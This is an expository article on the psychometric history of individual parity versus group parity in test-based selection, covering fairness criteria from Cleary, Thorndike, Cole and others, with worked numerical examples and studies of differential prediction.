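# Individual parity and group parity in selection, from 1970s test fairness to the COMPAS dispute

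## How selection by prediction works

Individual parity and group parity are two standards of fairness for institutions that select people by predicting how they will turn out. For example, colleges admit applicants they expect to earn good grades, employers hire people they expect to do the job well, and many American courts consult an estimate of the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. Individual parity compares one person with another, while group parity compares results for whole groups, such as black and white applicants or men and women. American psychometricians, who study the statistics of mental tests, worked out both standards between 1966 and 1976 and found that an institution can seldom meet both. The same conflict came up again in 2016 in a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal courts.

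In the standard case, more people apply than the institution can take. In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 research report for the American College Testing Program, the psychometrician Nancy Cole used hypothetical cases with 500 applicants for 100 openings. Real ratios can be much higher. In *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993), the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported that the State Department hired about 220 foreign service officers a year, mainly by examination, from 18,000 to 22,000 interested people.

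The institution would like to choose by the outcome it cares about, called the criterion, such as grades at the end of the first year or a supervisor's rating after six months. Because the criterion is not yet known at the time of the decision, the institution uses a predictor, which can be a test score or any other information available by then.

### From a score to a prediction

To connect the predictor to the criterion, the institution needs people for whom it already has both, usually past students or current employees. On a graph with the predictor on the horizontal axis and the criterion on the vertical axis, each person is a point, and the regression line is the straight line that fits the points best. Its equation is Ŷ = a + bX, where X is the predictor score and Ŷ is the average criterion value expected for people with that score. If the line for a college's past students were "grade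 average = 1 + 0.03 × score", the college would predict an average of 2.5 for an applicant who scored 50 and 3.1 for one who scored 70.

Selection uses two thresholds on these scales. The pass point is the level of the criterion that counts as success, such as a satisfactory rating or grades good enough to graduate. The cutoff is the predictor score above which the institution selects. The number of places usually determines the cutoff, because the institution ranks its applicants and selects from the top until the places are filled. The pass point depends more on judgment, and it discards information because it counts a brilliant student and a barely adequate one as the same success. Cole accepted this loss, arguing that institutions themselves often reward a minimum level of competence with a degree or continued employment.

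Individual outcomes scatter above and below the regression line, and the wider the scatter, the less accurate the predictions. The standard error of estimate measures this scatter and equals σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the criterion among all applicants and r is the correlation between predictor and criterion. The correlation is 0 when the score carries no information about the outcome and 1 when it determines the outcome exactly. With the usual bell-shaped scatter, an applicant whose predicted criterion is half a standard error above the pass point has about a 70% chance of success. An applicant's predicted success can therefore be expressed as either an expected criterion value or a probability of reaching the pass point.

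The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which public employment offices in the United States used to refer job seekers to employers, gives a realistic value of r. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1989 review of the test, put the average correlation between GATB scores and supervisors' ratings at .30 after statistical correction, with about 90% of the jobs studied between .20 and .40. At .30, √(1 − r²) is about .95, so knowing an applicant's score narrows the range of likely performance by only 5%. If half of all applicants would succeed, someone who scores one standard deviation above the average, higher than about five applicants in six, has a 62% chance of success. Someone who scores one standard deviation below the average has a 38% chance. An employer who fills hundreds of jobs will notice the benefit of such a test, but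 it is a weak guide to how any one person will perform.

### The two-by-two table

Selection sorts applicants into selected and rejected. The pass point sorts the same people into those who would succeed if they got a place and those who would fail. Crossing the two gives four cells. Suppose that 100 people apply for 40 jobs, that 50 of them would succeed, and that the employer uses a test with a correlation of about .30. The result would look roughly like this:

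| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Rejected | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that would succeed, here 50%. It depends on the applicants and the pass point, so the employer's choice of test or cutoff does not change it. The selection rate is the share that the employer selects, here 40%.

Two of the four cells are errors. The employer selects 15 people who fail and rejects 25 who would have succeeded. A lottery for the same 40 jobs would pick 20 successes on average, five fewer than the test. A perfect test would fill all 40 jobs with people who succeed, but it would still reject ten of the 50 applicants who could do so. Cole distinguished two reasons why people who could succeed are rejected. There are too few positions, and no one can predict with certainty who will succeed. In the example,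 scarcity accounts for ten of the 25 wrongful rejections and imperfect prediction for the other 15.

Moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better predictor reduces both. If the employer hired only the 20 highest scorers, about 7 hires would fail instead of 15, but the number of capable people turned away would rise from 25 to about 37.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. The 15 failed hires are 37.5% of the people the employer selected and 30% of the people who would have failed. The 25 wrongful rejections are 42% of the people the employer rejected and 50% of the people who would have succeeded. An employer worried about bad hires will look at the 37.5%, while a capable applicant has more reason to care about the 50%, which is that applicant's chance of rejection. Much of the dispute over individual and group parity is about which of these denominators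 matters.

### Why prediction fails, and the outcomes nobody sees

Some of the error comes from the test, which samples a few tasks on one occasion, while the job requires much more. The National Academies committee thought human performance "far too complex" for anything close to perfect prediction. Success also partly depends on events after the test, such as an illness or a change of supervisor. The criterion has faults too. A supervisor's rating is one person's opinion of someone's work, and the committee noted that its own comparisons held only if such ratings were valid.

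The institution also never observes the bottom row of the table. The employer in the example learns in time that 25 of its 40 hires succeeded, but not that 25 of the 60 people it rejected would also have succeeded, because they never did the job. It can calculate its selection rate and the success rate among its hires, but it must estimate the base rate among applicants and the number of wrongful rejections. An employer whose cutoff is much too high will see that its workforce is good, but not how many good applicants it rejected.

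Researchers can't observe the job performance of applicants who are not hired, so they study people who already have the job and extend the results to applicants. One GATB study that the National Academies committee used covered 136 working carpenters, who took the test and were rated by their supervisors. With cutoffs that the committee called arbitrary, 87 of the carpenters counted as good workers, and 19 of those 87 had failing scores. A system that screened applicants by test score would not have referred those 19 to the employer. The study could compare scores with performance even for carpenters who failed the test, because all of them were already employed. But this also meant that they were not a sample of applicants. They had come through some earlier hiring process, and people who had quit or lost the job were missing. Applying their regression line to new applicants assumes that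 the relation between score and performance is the same for people who were not hired.

Predicted success is always an estimate. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history of the subject, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) stress that we can observe whether a person succeeded after selection, but never how likely that person was to succeed beforehand. Any rule of the form "treat people with equal chances equally" therefore has to rely on chances estimated by a statistical model.

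### Why the question became urgent in the United States

Institutions already selected applicants this way before the 1960s, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 changed the law. Title VI prohibited discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that received federal money, which covered most universities. Title VII prohibited employment discrimination on the same grounds and also by religion and sex. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than white applicants on common ability tests, so any institution that selected the highest scorers took proportionally fewer of them. The new law raised the question of whether such selection was discrimination.

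The statute, Title VII, gave no clear answer. According to Camilli's *Test fairness* (2006), it made it unlawful to classify applicants in any way that would deprive an individual of opportunities because of race, but it also stated that employers need not give preferential treatment to any group merely to correct an imbalance in their workforce. In 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, issued its first guidelines on employment tests. It read the law as covering practices that harmed members of protected groups as well as intentional discrimination. Camilli describes a resulting tension. Title VII protects individuals, but the evidence for a violation often consists of group statistics, which can show discrimination without identifying any particular person who suffered it.

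A gap in average scores could not settle whether a test was fair. Cole, by then an executive at the Educational Testing Service, which produces the SAT, later made this point to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights using the example of height. A tape measure that shows men to be taller on average is not biased against women, but an employer who used height to fill a job in which height played no role would be treating women unfairly. Whether a score is fair depends on what someone infers from it. Psychometricians therefore turned from average scores to the relation between scores and later performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the burst of research from 1966 to 1976 to the pressure that the Civil Rights Act put on tests.

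Some critics wanted the testing to stop. According to its *About ABPsi*, the Association of Black Psychologists formed in September 1968 during the San Francisco meeting of the American Psychological Association (APA), which it accused of condoning racism. It soon called for a moratorium on testing, in 1968 according to a 2021 historical review for the APA, or in 1969 according to Hutchinson and Mitchell. The association charged that the tests were culturally biased and racist, and that institutions used them to justify denying black people economic opportunities. The APA responded with a committee, which acknowledged problems but blamed the misuse and misinterpretation of tests more than the tests themselves. In 1974 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, demanded a moratorium on all standardized tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing replied that the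 alternatives, especially interviews, would allow more prejudice.

Individual parity reflects the intuition that two people with the same predicted success should get the same answer, regardless of group. The intuition behind group parity is that selection should not leave one group as a whole worse off than another. Writers have measured "worse off" by different quantities: the share of each group selected, that share relative to the group's base rate, or the chance of selection for those who would succeed. In 1972, Cole counted six rival models of fair selection. Three of them impose a group requirement of this kind, and they can pick different people from the same pool of applicants, so a claim that a procedure violates group parity means little unless it specifies which quantity differs.

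## Individual parity: equal treatment for equal predictions

The American industrial psychologist Robert Guion gave the first well-known statement of individual parity in 1966. He wrote that an employer discriminates unfairly when two people are equally likely to succeed at a job but not equally likely to get it. He saw this as partly a technical matter, and Hutchinson and Mitchell quote his remark that ethical responsibility "begins with technical competence".

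Even a lottery satisfies Guion's definition, taken literally, because everyone in it has the same chance of the job. Guion ruled out treating people with equal prospects differently, but he did not say what a selector should do when prospects differ. Two other definitions from the same years lead to a selection rule.

T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, defined test bias by errors of prediction. Suppose a college uses one regression line to predict all its students' grades from their test scores. The test underpredicts black students' grades if they regularly earn higher grades than the line predicts, and overpredicts them if they regularly earn lower ones. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased with respect to a group in either case, though she thought "unfair" fitted best when the prediction was too low. A college can turn this definition into a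 selection rule by predicting each applicant's grades with an equation fitted to the applicant's own group, then admitting the applicants with the highest predictions. Cole described this in 1972 as the procedure institutions most commonly used.

Individual parity sometimes requires different cutoff scores for different groups. In Cole's Case A, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and minority applicants go on to do better than majority applicants with the same score. Individual parity then requires a cutoff one standard deviation lower for the minority group, and the college admits 20% of each group.

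Einhorn and Bass, in 1971, started from the risk of failure. An employer who will accept a risk of at most 30% hires everyone with at least a 70% chance of success, whatever their group. If the number of places is fixed, the employer adjusts the acceptable risk until the places are full, keeping it the same for each group. With bell-shaped scatter around the regression line, an applicant's chance of success is

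Φ((Ŷ − Yₚ) / s),

where Ŷ is the predicted criterion value, Yₚ is the pass point, s is the standard error of estimate in the applicant's group, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets.

As long as s is the same in both groups, a higher predicted value always means a higher chance of success, so Cleary's rule and Einhorn and Bass's rule pick the same people. They part when prediction is less precise in one group. Suppose a college counts a grade average of 2.0 as success, and s is 0.5 in group A but 1.0 in group B:

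| Predicted grade average | Chance of success, group A | Chance of success, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 84% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 31% |

Cleary's rule treats two applicants with a predicted average of 2.5 as equals. Einhorn and Bass's rule favors the one from group A, who is more likely to pass because predictions for that group are more reliable. Below the pass point, it favors the applicant with the less reliable prediction, because a student predicted to fail is more likely to pass if the prediction is unreliable. "Equal predictions" can therefore mean equal expected grades or equal chances of passing, and a college has to choose between them.

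### Why one threshold yields the most successes

A short exchange argument shows why a single threshold appeals to institutions. Suppose a college has a fixed number of places and knows each applicant's probability of success. The expected number of successes is the sum of the selected applicants' probabilities.

Now suppose the college has selected Ben, whose probability is .55, and rejected Ana, whose probability is .70. Swapping them uses the same number of places and raises the expected number of successes by .15. Replacing any selected applicant with a rejected one who has a higher probability raises it by the difference between their probabilities. The best selection therefore leaves no such swap available, so everyone selected has a probability at least as high as everyone rejected. This amounts to one threshold for all applicants, with a free choice only among people tied at the threshold.

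Nothing in the proof refers to groups. Group membership matters only if it helps the college estimate the probabilities. With expected grades in place of probabilities, the same argument shows that Cleary's rule gives the highest average grades.

The proof holds only if the probabilities are accurate, one person's success does not depend on who else gets in, and every success counts the same. If a college has reason to value some successes more than others, swapping Ben for Ana may no longer be an improvement.

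### The moral case

Defenders of individual parity also think it is just. In 1974 the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter appealed to "the principle of individualized treatment based on individual merit" (quoted in Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, 2010). Under that principle, it is unfair to overestimate or underestimate a person's performance, and equally unfair to do so for a whole group. An institution that follows the rule can tell every rejected applicant that the people who got in had better prospects.

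In *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (2025), the psychologist Lubinski defends individual parity. He argues that abilities vary far more within demographic groups than between them, so a person's group is a poor guide to what that person can do. He considers stereotyping wrong because "it negates treating each person as an individual". He also thinks good tests protect outsiders. In the 1920s Harvard's president, Abbott Lawrence Lowell, designed an admissions policy to keep down the number of Jewish students. Lubinski credits Henry Chauncey, a Harvard admissions officer who looked for talent among poor students, with helping to correct it. Lubinski also considers people other than the applicants, since patients and airline passengers have an interest in how medical schools and airlines select.

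The rule is in some tension with this justification. If the regression lines of two groups differ, accurate prediction requires a separate equation for each group, and two people with identical scores then get different predictions because of their group. Someone who wants institutions to treat people as individuals might reasonably object. But if the college ignores group membership, its predictions will be consistently too high or too low for at least one group, which is what Cleary called bias.

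### Cole's objection: who pays for a poor predictor?

Cole pointed out that under individual parity, an institution that knows little about the members of some group raises their cutoff, though one might expect it to give them the benefit of the doubt.

Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups would succeed. The employer's test has a correlation of .60 with job performance in group A but only .30 in group B, and the employer hires anyone with at least a 70% chance of success. In group A, an applicant needs a score 0.7 standard deviations above the group's average, which 24% reach. In group B, an applicant needs a score 1.67 standard deviations above average, which only 5% reach. If the employer instead follows Cleary's rule and requires the same predicted performance from both groups, the share of group B that qualifies rises to 8%. Fewer members of group B qualify, even though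 the same proportion would succeed, because a weak test leaves everyone's estimated chance close to the group's base rate. If the test were uninformative, everyone in group B would have an estimated 50% chance and the employer would hire none of them.

Cole's Case C is an example. Both groups have the same average and spread on the test and the criterion, but the minority group's regression line is flatter. Under either rule the college takes very few minority applicants, and those who could have succeeded have almost no chance of a place. In Case D the minority line is flatter and also lies below the majority line in the range that matters. About 16 of the 100 minority applicants (15.9%) could succeed if admitted, but the college takes none of them and gives all 100 places to majority applicants. Under Cole's own criterion, which equalizes the chance of selection among people who would succeed,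 the college would take 17% of the minority group.

Cole thought that a capable applicant in this position "will rightly blame the institution for its failure to find a good predictor". In her view, the institution chose the test, so it should bear the consequences of the test's weakness by selecting more people from the group, not fewer. She calculated that moving from Einhorn and Bass's rule to her own would moderately lower the share of selected applicants who succeed, from 88% to 81% in Case C and from 81% to 75% in Case D.

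Case C is better evidence for the objection than Case D, because the minority group in Case D also has a lower base rate, which alone would keep most of its members below a demanding threshold. In Cole's Case E, for example, the minority group has the steeper line but lower averages, and the college still takes only two minority applicants.

Defenders of individual parity can reply with the exchange argument. About 16 minority applicants in Case D could succeed, but the college doesn't know which ones. To admit some of them, it must displace applicants with better estimated chances than those it admits instead. In the two-group example, hiring 24% of group B as well would mean accepting applicants with a 59% chance of success, while the minimum for group A stays at 70% or rises. Cole's figures for Case D imply six more failures per 100 places. Besides the institution, this also harms the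 majority applicants who lose their places, and they didn't choose the test any more than the minority applicants did.

A weak test hurts a group when the threshold is above the group's base rate but helps it when the threshold is below. If the employer in the example accepted anyone with at least a 30% chance, it would hire 76% of group A and 95% of group B. Cole found that her own criterion could favor either side. When she swapped the minority and majority data in Cases B to E, individual parity was unfair to the majority by that criterion. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the psychometricians Petersen and Novick later argued that models built on group parity could sanction the discrimination they were meant to remedy.

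The reply does not answer one part of the objection. Under individual parity, the college in Case D has little reason to look for a better predictor, though everyone in this dispute would welcome one. It can fill its 100 places from 400 majority applicants and will hardly notice the minority applicants it misses who could have succeeded. A college that had to admit minority applicants in proportion to the number who could succeed would have a strong reason to find out who they were.

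### Do tests over- or underpredict?

How much this matters in practice depends on how regression lines differ between groups. Cleary compared black and white students at three integrated colleges. Researchers already knew that the SAT, the standard college admission test, predicted grades at black colleges about as well as at white ones. But Clark and Plotkin had suggested in 1963 that it might not work for black students at integrated colleges. Cleary doubted their evidence, partly because they had complete information only for a highly selected group of students and gave the same weight to grades from more and less selective colleges.

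Finding enough black students to study was difficult. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many were on campus, and some colleges had too few for an analysis once the students were counted. Most colleges also kept no record of race. At the first college in the study, two people independently judged race from identification photographs, a third settled disagreements, and Cleary checked the result against a list from the NAACP. She compared all the black students there with two samples of white students, one random and one matched to the black students by curriculum and class. The matching was meant to keep a difference in courses from looking like a difference in prediction. She then compared the regressions of college grades on SAT scores, adding high school rank where she had it.

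At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines. At the third, in the Southwest, the lines differed, and the common line predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. By her definition, the SAT was slightly biased in favor of black students there. She drew no general conclusion from three colleges. The samples were small (the second college had 148 black students), so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

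Temp (1971), in a second report titled *Test Bias*, extended the comparison to 13 institutions and looked particularly for underprediction of black students' grades. Cole drew on both studies and on one from the University of Illinois, and concluded that the minority line was very rarely parallel to and above the majority line, the pattern in her Case A. More often the lines were similar, or the majority line was higher.

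Later research mostly agreed, and by 2010 this view was nearly settled. As Aguinis and colleagues summarize, the lines for different groups have the same slope, and where they differ in height, a common line overpredicts the minority group's performance. Researchers had reached similar conclusions in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa. Mattern and Patterson, who worked for the College Board, which owns the SAT, later studied students who entered 177 American institutions between 2006 and 2008 and again found consistent overprediction of Black students' grades.

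If a common line overpredicts Black students' grades, a college that switched to separate equations would require higher scores from Black applicants than from white applicants. More accurate prediction would then be unlikely to bring in more minority students, because the common line already gives Black applicants a small advantage over strict individual parity.

#### A challenge to the usual method

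Aguinis and colleagues argued that the consensus rested on a faulty procedure. Researchers normally fit the equation

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG,

where G is 1 for members of the minority group and 0 for everyone else. A nonzero b₂ means that the lines differ in height, and a nonzero b₃ means that they differ in slope.

Their first complaint was that most studies are too small to detect a difference in slope. One review of 406 studies published between 1954 and 1969 found a median sample of 68 people. Large samples don't necessarily solve the problem. Rotundo and Sackett (1999) had data on 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, with test scores correlating with performance at .15 for white workers and .10 for Black workers, and detected no slope difference. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that, if the true difference were as large as the observed one, the study had only a 10% chance of detecting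 it. The difficulty of detecting slope differences bears directly on Cole's objection, because the minority group has the flatter line in her Case C.

Their other complaint was that an imperfect test can create the appearance of overprediction. Suppose two applicants both score 60 on a test, one from a group that averages 50 and one from a group that averages 40. A score above the group average partly reflects luck on the day. If the test has a reliability of .80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences, then the best estimate of true ability is .80 × 60 + .20 × 50 = 58 for the first applicant and .80 × 60 + .20 × 40 = 56 for the second. Even if ability translates into performance in the same way for both groups, the second applicant will on average do worse than the first. With a reliability of .80, a gap of one standard deviation and a minority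 share of 20%, Aguinis and colleagues found that a study of 250 people would falsely show a difference in height 12% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. With 1,500 people, the rate would be 46%. They then simulated more than three million combinations of conditions and concluded that the standard method tends to miss differences in slope and to find overprediction that isn't there.

The overprediction is real when we compare people with the same score, because their later performance does differ by group. It is not a sign that equally able people perform differently depending on their group. But a college sees scores, not true abilities, so the right predictions in the example are 58 and 56. A college that followed individual parity strictly would prefer the applicant from the higher-scoring group although both earned the same score, which few defenders of testing would want to justify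 to the other applicant.

#### The dispute since 2010

In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2023), Aguinis and Culpepper used Mattern and Patterson's data to compare a model with a single line against models that let the lines differ. The model in which both slope and height differed fit best in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 of Latino and white students. This is good evidence against identical lines, but fit alone does not show how large the differences are or whom they favor.

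The older view still has strong support on those questions. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems* (Dahlke and Sackett, 2021) combined several predictors into one, as colleges do, and concluded that the familiar pattern of small overprediction holds across institutions. The College Board funded the research, and Sackett had consulted for the Board.

The evidence on Hispanic workers is less settled. In 2020 Berry and colleagues combined 305 samples and concluded that ability tests often underpredict the job performance of Hispanic applicants. A reanalysis, *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and Berry, 2023), used 119 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery and found that tests overpredict Hispanic performance under some assumptions about how to correct for employers' earlier screening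 of the workers in the data. When the direction of the bias depends on such a correction, an employer can't be very confident that it is treating equally promising applicants equally.

A broader review, *A validation review of the SAT and ACT for college and university admissions decisions* (Amrein-Beardsley, Azizova and colleagues, 2025), covered 72 articles. It rated the SAT and its main competitor, the ACT, as psychometrically strong but questioned the validity of decisions based on them, especially for students from racial minorities and poorer families.

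*Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* (Mbekeani and Koretz, 2024), a study of 2011 graduates of New York City's public high schools, suggests that Black and Hispanic students may earn lower college grades than predicted partly because they attended high schools whose graduates, regardless of race, do worse in college than their scores predict. If so, a college could make its predictions more accurate without using race by adding the high school to its equation. The equation would then predict lower grades for every applicant from those schools, including those who would do well.

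## Group parity: four things it has meant

Individual parity allows a college to reject a student from one of those high schools who would have done well, as long as it also rejects everyone else with the same low prediction. Group parity compares whole groups. An invented example shows how four versions of it differ.

An employer receives 200 applications from group A and 200 from group B, and sorts the applicants into four bands by test score. Applicants in the same band have the same chance of success whichever group they belong to, but group A has more high scorers.

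| Score band | Chance of success | Applicants, group A | Applicants, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Second | 60% | 40 | 30 |
| Third | 40% | 80 | 30 |
| Bottom | 20% | 40 | 130 |
| All bands | | 200 | 200 |
| Would succeed | | 100 | 65 |

The employer hires everyone in the top two bands. It hires 80 people from group A, 60 of whom succeed, and 40 from group B, 27 of whom succeed. The employer has treated everyone with the same predicted success alike, so it satisfies individual parity, but it violates all four versions of group parity.

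### Equal selection rates

The simplest version compares the share of each group that gets a place:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The employer hired 80 of 200 applicants from group A (40%) and 40 of 200 from group B (20%), so it fails to meet the requirement of equal selection rates. To meet it without changing the cutoff for group A, the employer would have to hire 80 applicants from group B, including ten from the bottom band.

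Cole called rules of this kind the quota model. The institution decides in advance, based on a value judgment about fairness, what share of the places each group should have. Selection rates are equal if each group's quota matches its share of the applicants, but they can be very unequal if it matches the group's share of the population instead. If women are half the population but only 20 of 100 applicants, giving them half of 20 places means selecting 50% of the women and 12.5% of the men.

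Cole accepted that quotas could be useful where society had decided to favor some group, but objected that they put other considerations above the criterion. She argued that an applicant who gets a place, works hard and then fails gains little, and she wanted institutions to weigh the social good of selecting more people from a group against the harm of large-scale failure.

Equal selection rates have the practical advantage that anyone with a list of applicants and a list of hires can check them. The other three criteria depend on who succeeds, and two of them also depend on how rejected applicants would have done, which nobody observes.

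### Thorndike's constant ratio

In 1971 the educational psychologist Robert L. Thorndike proposed that selection rates should stand in the same proportion as base rates. In Cole's illustration, 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, so the selection rates should also stand at 50 to 80. An institution could take 25% and 40%, for example. As a formula:

P(selected | A) / P(success | A) = P(selected | B) / P(success | B)

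In the example, the ratio is .40/.50 = .80 for group A but .20/.325 = .62 for group B. The employer would have to hire 52 people from group B to raise that group's ratio to .80.

Thorndike thought that fairness depended on how an institution uses test scores, and that a shared regression line did not make that use fair. The example shows why someone might agree. Group B has 65 people who could do the job for every 100 in group A, but it gets only 50 jobs for every 100 that go to group A. If the employer could identify and hire exactly the people who would succeed, group B would get 65. Its members lose the other 15 jobs because the test is imperfect. Cole saw the same appeal in the rule, which stops an institution from selecting too heavily from a group it can predict well when many people in the other group could also succeed.

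Hutchinson and Mitchell record that Thorndike called the discussion oversimplified because it assumed that the available criterion was perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased.

### Cole's equal opportunity

Thorndike's rule determines how many people from each group get in, but it doesn't matter to the rule whether they are the ones who would succeed. Cole offered her own criterion, which she published in a journal in 1973, as a refinement. It compares the chances of the people who would succeed:

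P(selected | success, A) = P(selected | success, B)

The employer hired 60 of the 100 people in group A who would succeed (60%), but only 27 of the 65 in group B (42%). To give capable members of group B the same 60% chance, it would have to hire all 70 people in that group's top three bands, 39 of whom would succeed.

Cole argued from the applicant's side. She wrote that someone who could do the job "deserves a guarantee of fairness in selection". An institution will always turn away some capable applicants, but she thought their chance of selection should not depend on their group. She said her rule offered "not the opportunity to fail but the opportunity to succeed", which distinguishes it from a quota.

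Cole's other reason, which was also her objection to individual parity, was that the institution, not the applicant, should bear the consequences of poor prediction. If the test carried no information about group B, her rule would make the employer hire 120 people from that group by lottery to get 39 who succeed, and the other 81 would fail. With the test in the example, 31 would fail, and with a perfect test, none would. Cole also allowed the employer to use different tests for different groups.

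But the 81 people who fail would be harmed as well as the institution, losing time and perhaps their confidence. Cole conceded that it is natural for an institution that invests heavily in each person to look for those most likely to succeed. She gave the applicant's claim priority where the investment is "not prohibitive", and thought that claim hardest to deny when the institution is a public college or a government agency.

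### Equal success among those selected

The fourth criterion reverses Cole's conditional probability:

P(success | selected, A) = P(success | selected, B)

In the example, 60 of the 80 hires from group A succeed (75%), compared with 27 of the 40 from group B (67.5%). The employer can close this gap by hiring fewer people from group B. If it takes all ten in the top band and only ten of the 30 in the second, 15 of the 20 succeed (75%).

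So a rule in the group parity family can leave the lower-scoring group with half as many jobs as individual parity does. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) shows a more general pattern in tests that measure the same thing in the same way in two groups that differ in average ability but not in spread. Both the chance of selection for capable people and the success rate of those selected are higher in the higher-scoring group. Equalizing the chance of selection for capable people therefore means lowering the lower-scoring group's cutoff, while equalizing the success rate means raising it.

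Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, introduced the criterion but, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, did not advocate it. Some writers credit it to Einhorn and Bass, as Lewis (1979) does in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration. But Einhorn and Bass equalized the chance of success of the last person hired from each group, while Linn's criterion equalizes the average chance over everyone hired from each group. The employer in the example already satisfies Einhorn and Bass, because the weakest hire in each group has a 60% chance of success, but fails Linn's criterion because more of the hires from group A come from the top band. To satisfy Linn's criterion, the employer must reject people from group B who have a 60% chance while hiring people from group A who have the same chance, which is what Guion called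 unfair discrimination.

### How far apart the criteria are

Here is what each rule would mean for group B if the employer left its cutoff for group A alone.

| Rule | Hires from group B | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal success among those selected | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Individual parity (one cutoff) | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Constant ratio | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| Equal opportunity | 70 | 39 | 31 |
| Equal selection rates | 80 | 41 | 39 |

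The order can change. In Cole's Case C, the groups have the same averages but the test predicts less well for the minority, and equal opportunity then requires selecting a larger share of the minority than of the majority.

A simple identity connects the three criteria that refer to success. There are two ways to count the people in a group who are both selected and successful: the base rate times the chance of selection for those who would succeed, or the selection rate times the success rate of those selected. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

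selection rate / base rate = P(selected | success) / P(success | selected).

For group A this is .60/.75 = .80, which is Thorndike's ratio. An institution that satisfies any two of the three criteria therefore also satisfies the third. When the base rates differ and the test is imperfect, it usually satisfies at most one. In 1971 the psychometrician Richard Darlington compared such criteria using correlations. He described Thorndike's as a compromise between Cleary's criterion and one close to Cole's, and warned that it "may end up satisfying nobody".

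### What Sawyer, Cole and Cole meant by the term

In 1976, Richard Sawyer, Nancy Cole and James Cole used "group parity" to mean the constant ratio, equal opportunity and equal success among those selected, not equal selection rates. In the passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, "equal treatment for equal prediction" conflicts with "equal selection for equal success", which is Cole's criterion.

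The conflict in Sawyer, Cole and Cole remains even for someone who thinks that only people who can do the job have any claim to it, because 60% of those people get hired in group A and 42% in group B. Later writers often obscure this by using "group parity" or "group fairness" as if it meant equal selection rates. The conflict then looks like a dispute over quotas, and an obvious reply is that an employer should care whether people can do the job, which Sawyer, Cole and Cole would have agreed with.

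### The converse objection

In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick pointed out that each criterion based on success has a converse, which applies the same idea to rejection and failure. If it is fair to select people in proportion to successes, it should be equally fair to reject them in proportion to failures, but the two requirements usually conflict.

Dividing jobs in proportion to the people who would succeed can produce a very different workforce from dividing rejections in proportion to the people who would fail, even though the two sound like the same principle. Suppose the employer in the example has only 66 jobs. Group A has 100 people who would succeed and group B has 65, so the constant ratio gives group A 40 jobs and group B 26. Group A also has 100 people who would fail, and group B has 135. If the employer divides the 334 rejections in that proportion, 142 go to group A and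 192 to group B, which leaves 58 jobs for group A and 8 for group B.

The two versions agree only if the groups have the same base rate, or if each group's selection rate equals its base rate. In the example, the second condition would require 165 jobs, one for each person who would succeed.

Cole's criterion also has a converse, under which people who would fail should have the same chance of rejection in each group. With group A's original cutoff, this would require 63 hires from group B instead of 70. The converse of Linn's criterion is an equal failure rate among rejected applicants, which no cutoff for group B achieves in the example. Two thirds of group A's rejected applicants would have failed. In group B, the figure would be 67.5% if the employer rejected everyone, and hiring the best applicants would raise it. Equal selection rates don't have this problem, because they also make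 rejection rates equal.

Petersen and Novick considered requiring a criterion and its converse together, but thought this would work only in unusual circumstances. They believed that satisfying Cole's criterion and its converse required equal base rates, but Hutchinson and Mitchell found that it does not. If a test separates future successes from future failures equally well in both groups, it can satisfy the criterion and its converse with a different cutoff for each group.

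The objection is stronger against Thorndike than against Cole. She can answer that a person who would succeed has a claim to a place and a person who would fail does not, so there is no reason to treat selection and rejection symmetrically. Thorndike's ratio compares two group totals, so it is harder to say whose claim it protects, or why that claim should be measured only by selection and success and not also by rejection and failure.

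#### A repair by subtraction

Cahan and Gamliel (2006), in *Definition and Measurement of Selection Bias*, traced the inconsistency to the use of ratios. If a share P of a group gets in, a share 1 − P does not, and switching from P to 1 − P preserves the size of the difference between two rates but not their ratio. They proposed a constant difference, meaning that the selection rate minus the base rate should be the same in each group. With 66 jobs, group A would get about 50 and group B about 16. Each group's selection rate is then about 25 percentage points below its base rate, and its rejection rate is about 25 points above its failure rate, so the converse gives the same answer.

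The repair removes the contradiction but can fail when jobs are very scarce. With only 30 jobs, a constant difference would require a negative selection rate for group B. More generally, the choice between ratios and differences remains open. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. Avoiding the converse problem might be such a reason.

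### Moving the pass point

Every criterion except equal selection rates requires someone to choose a pass point. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, choosing a suitable pass point can make any gap in selection rates satisfy the constant ratio.

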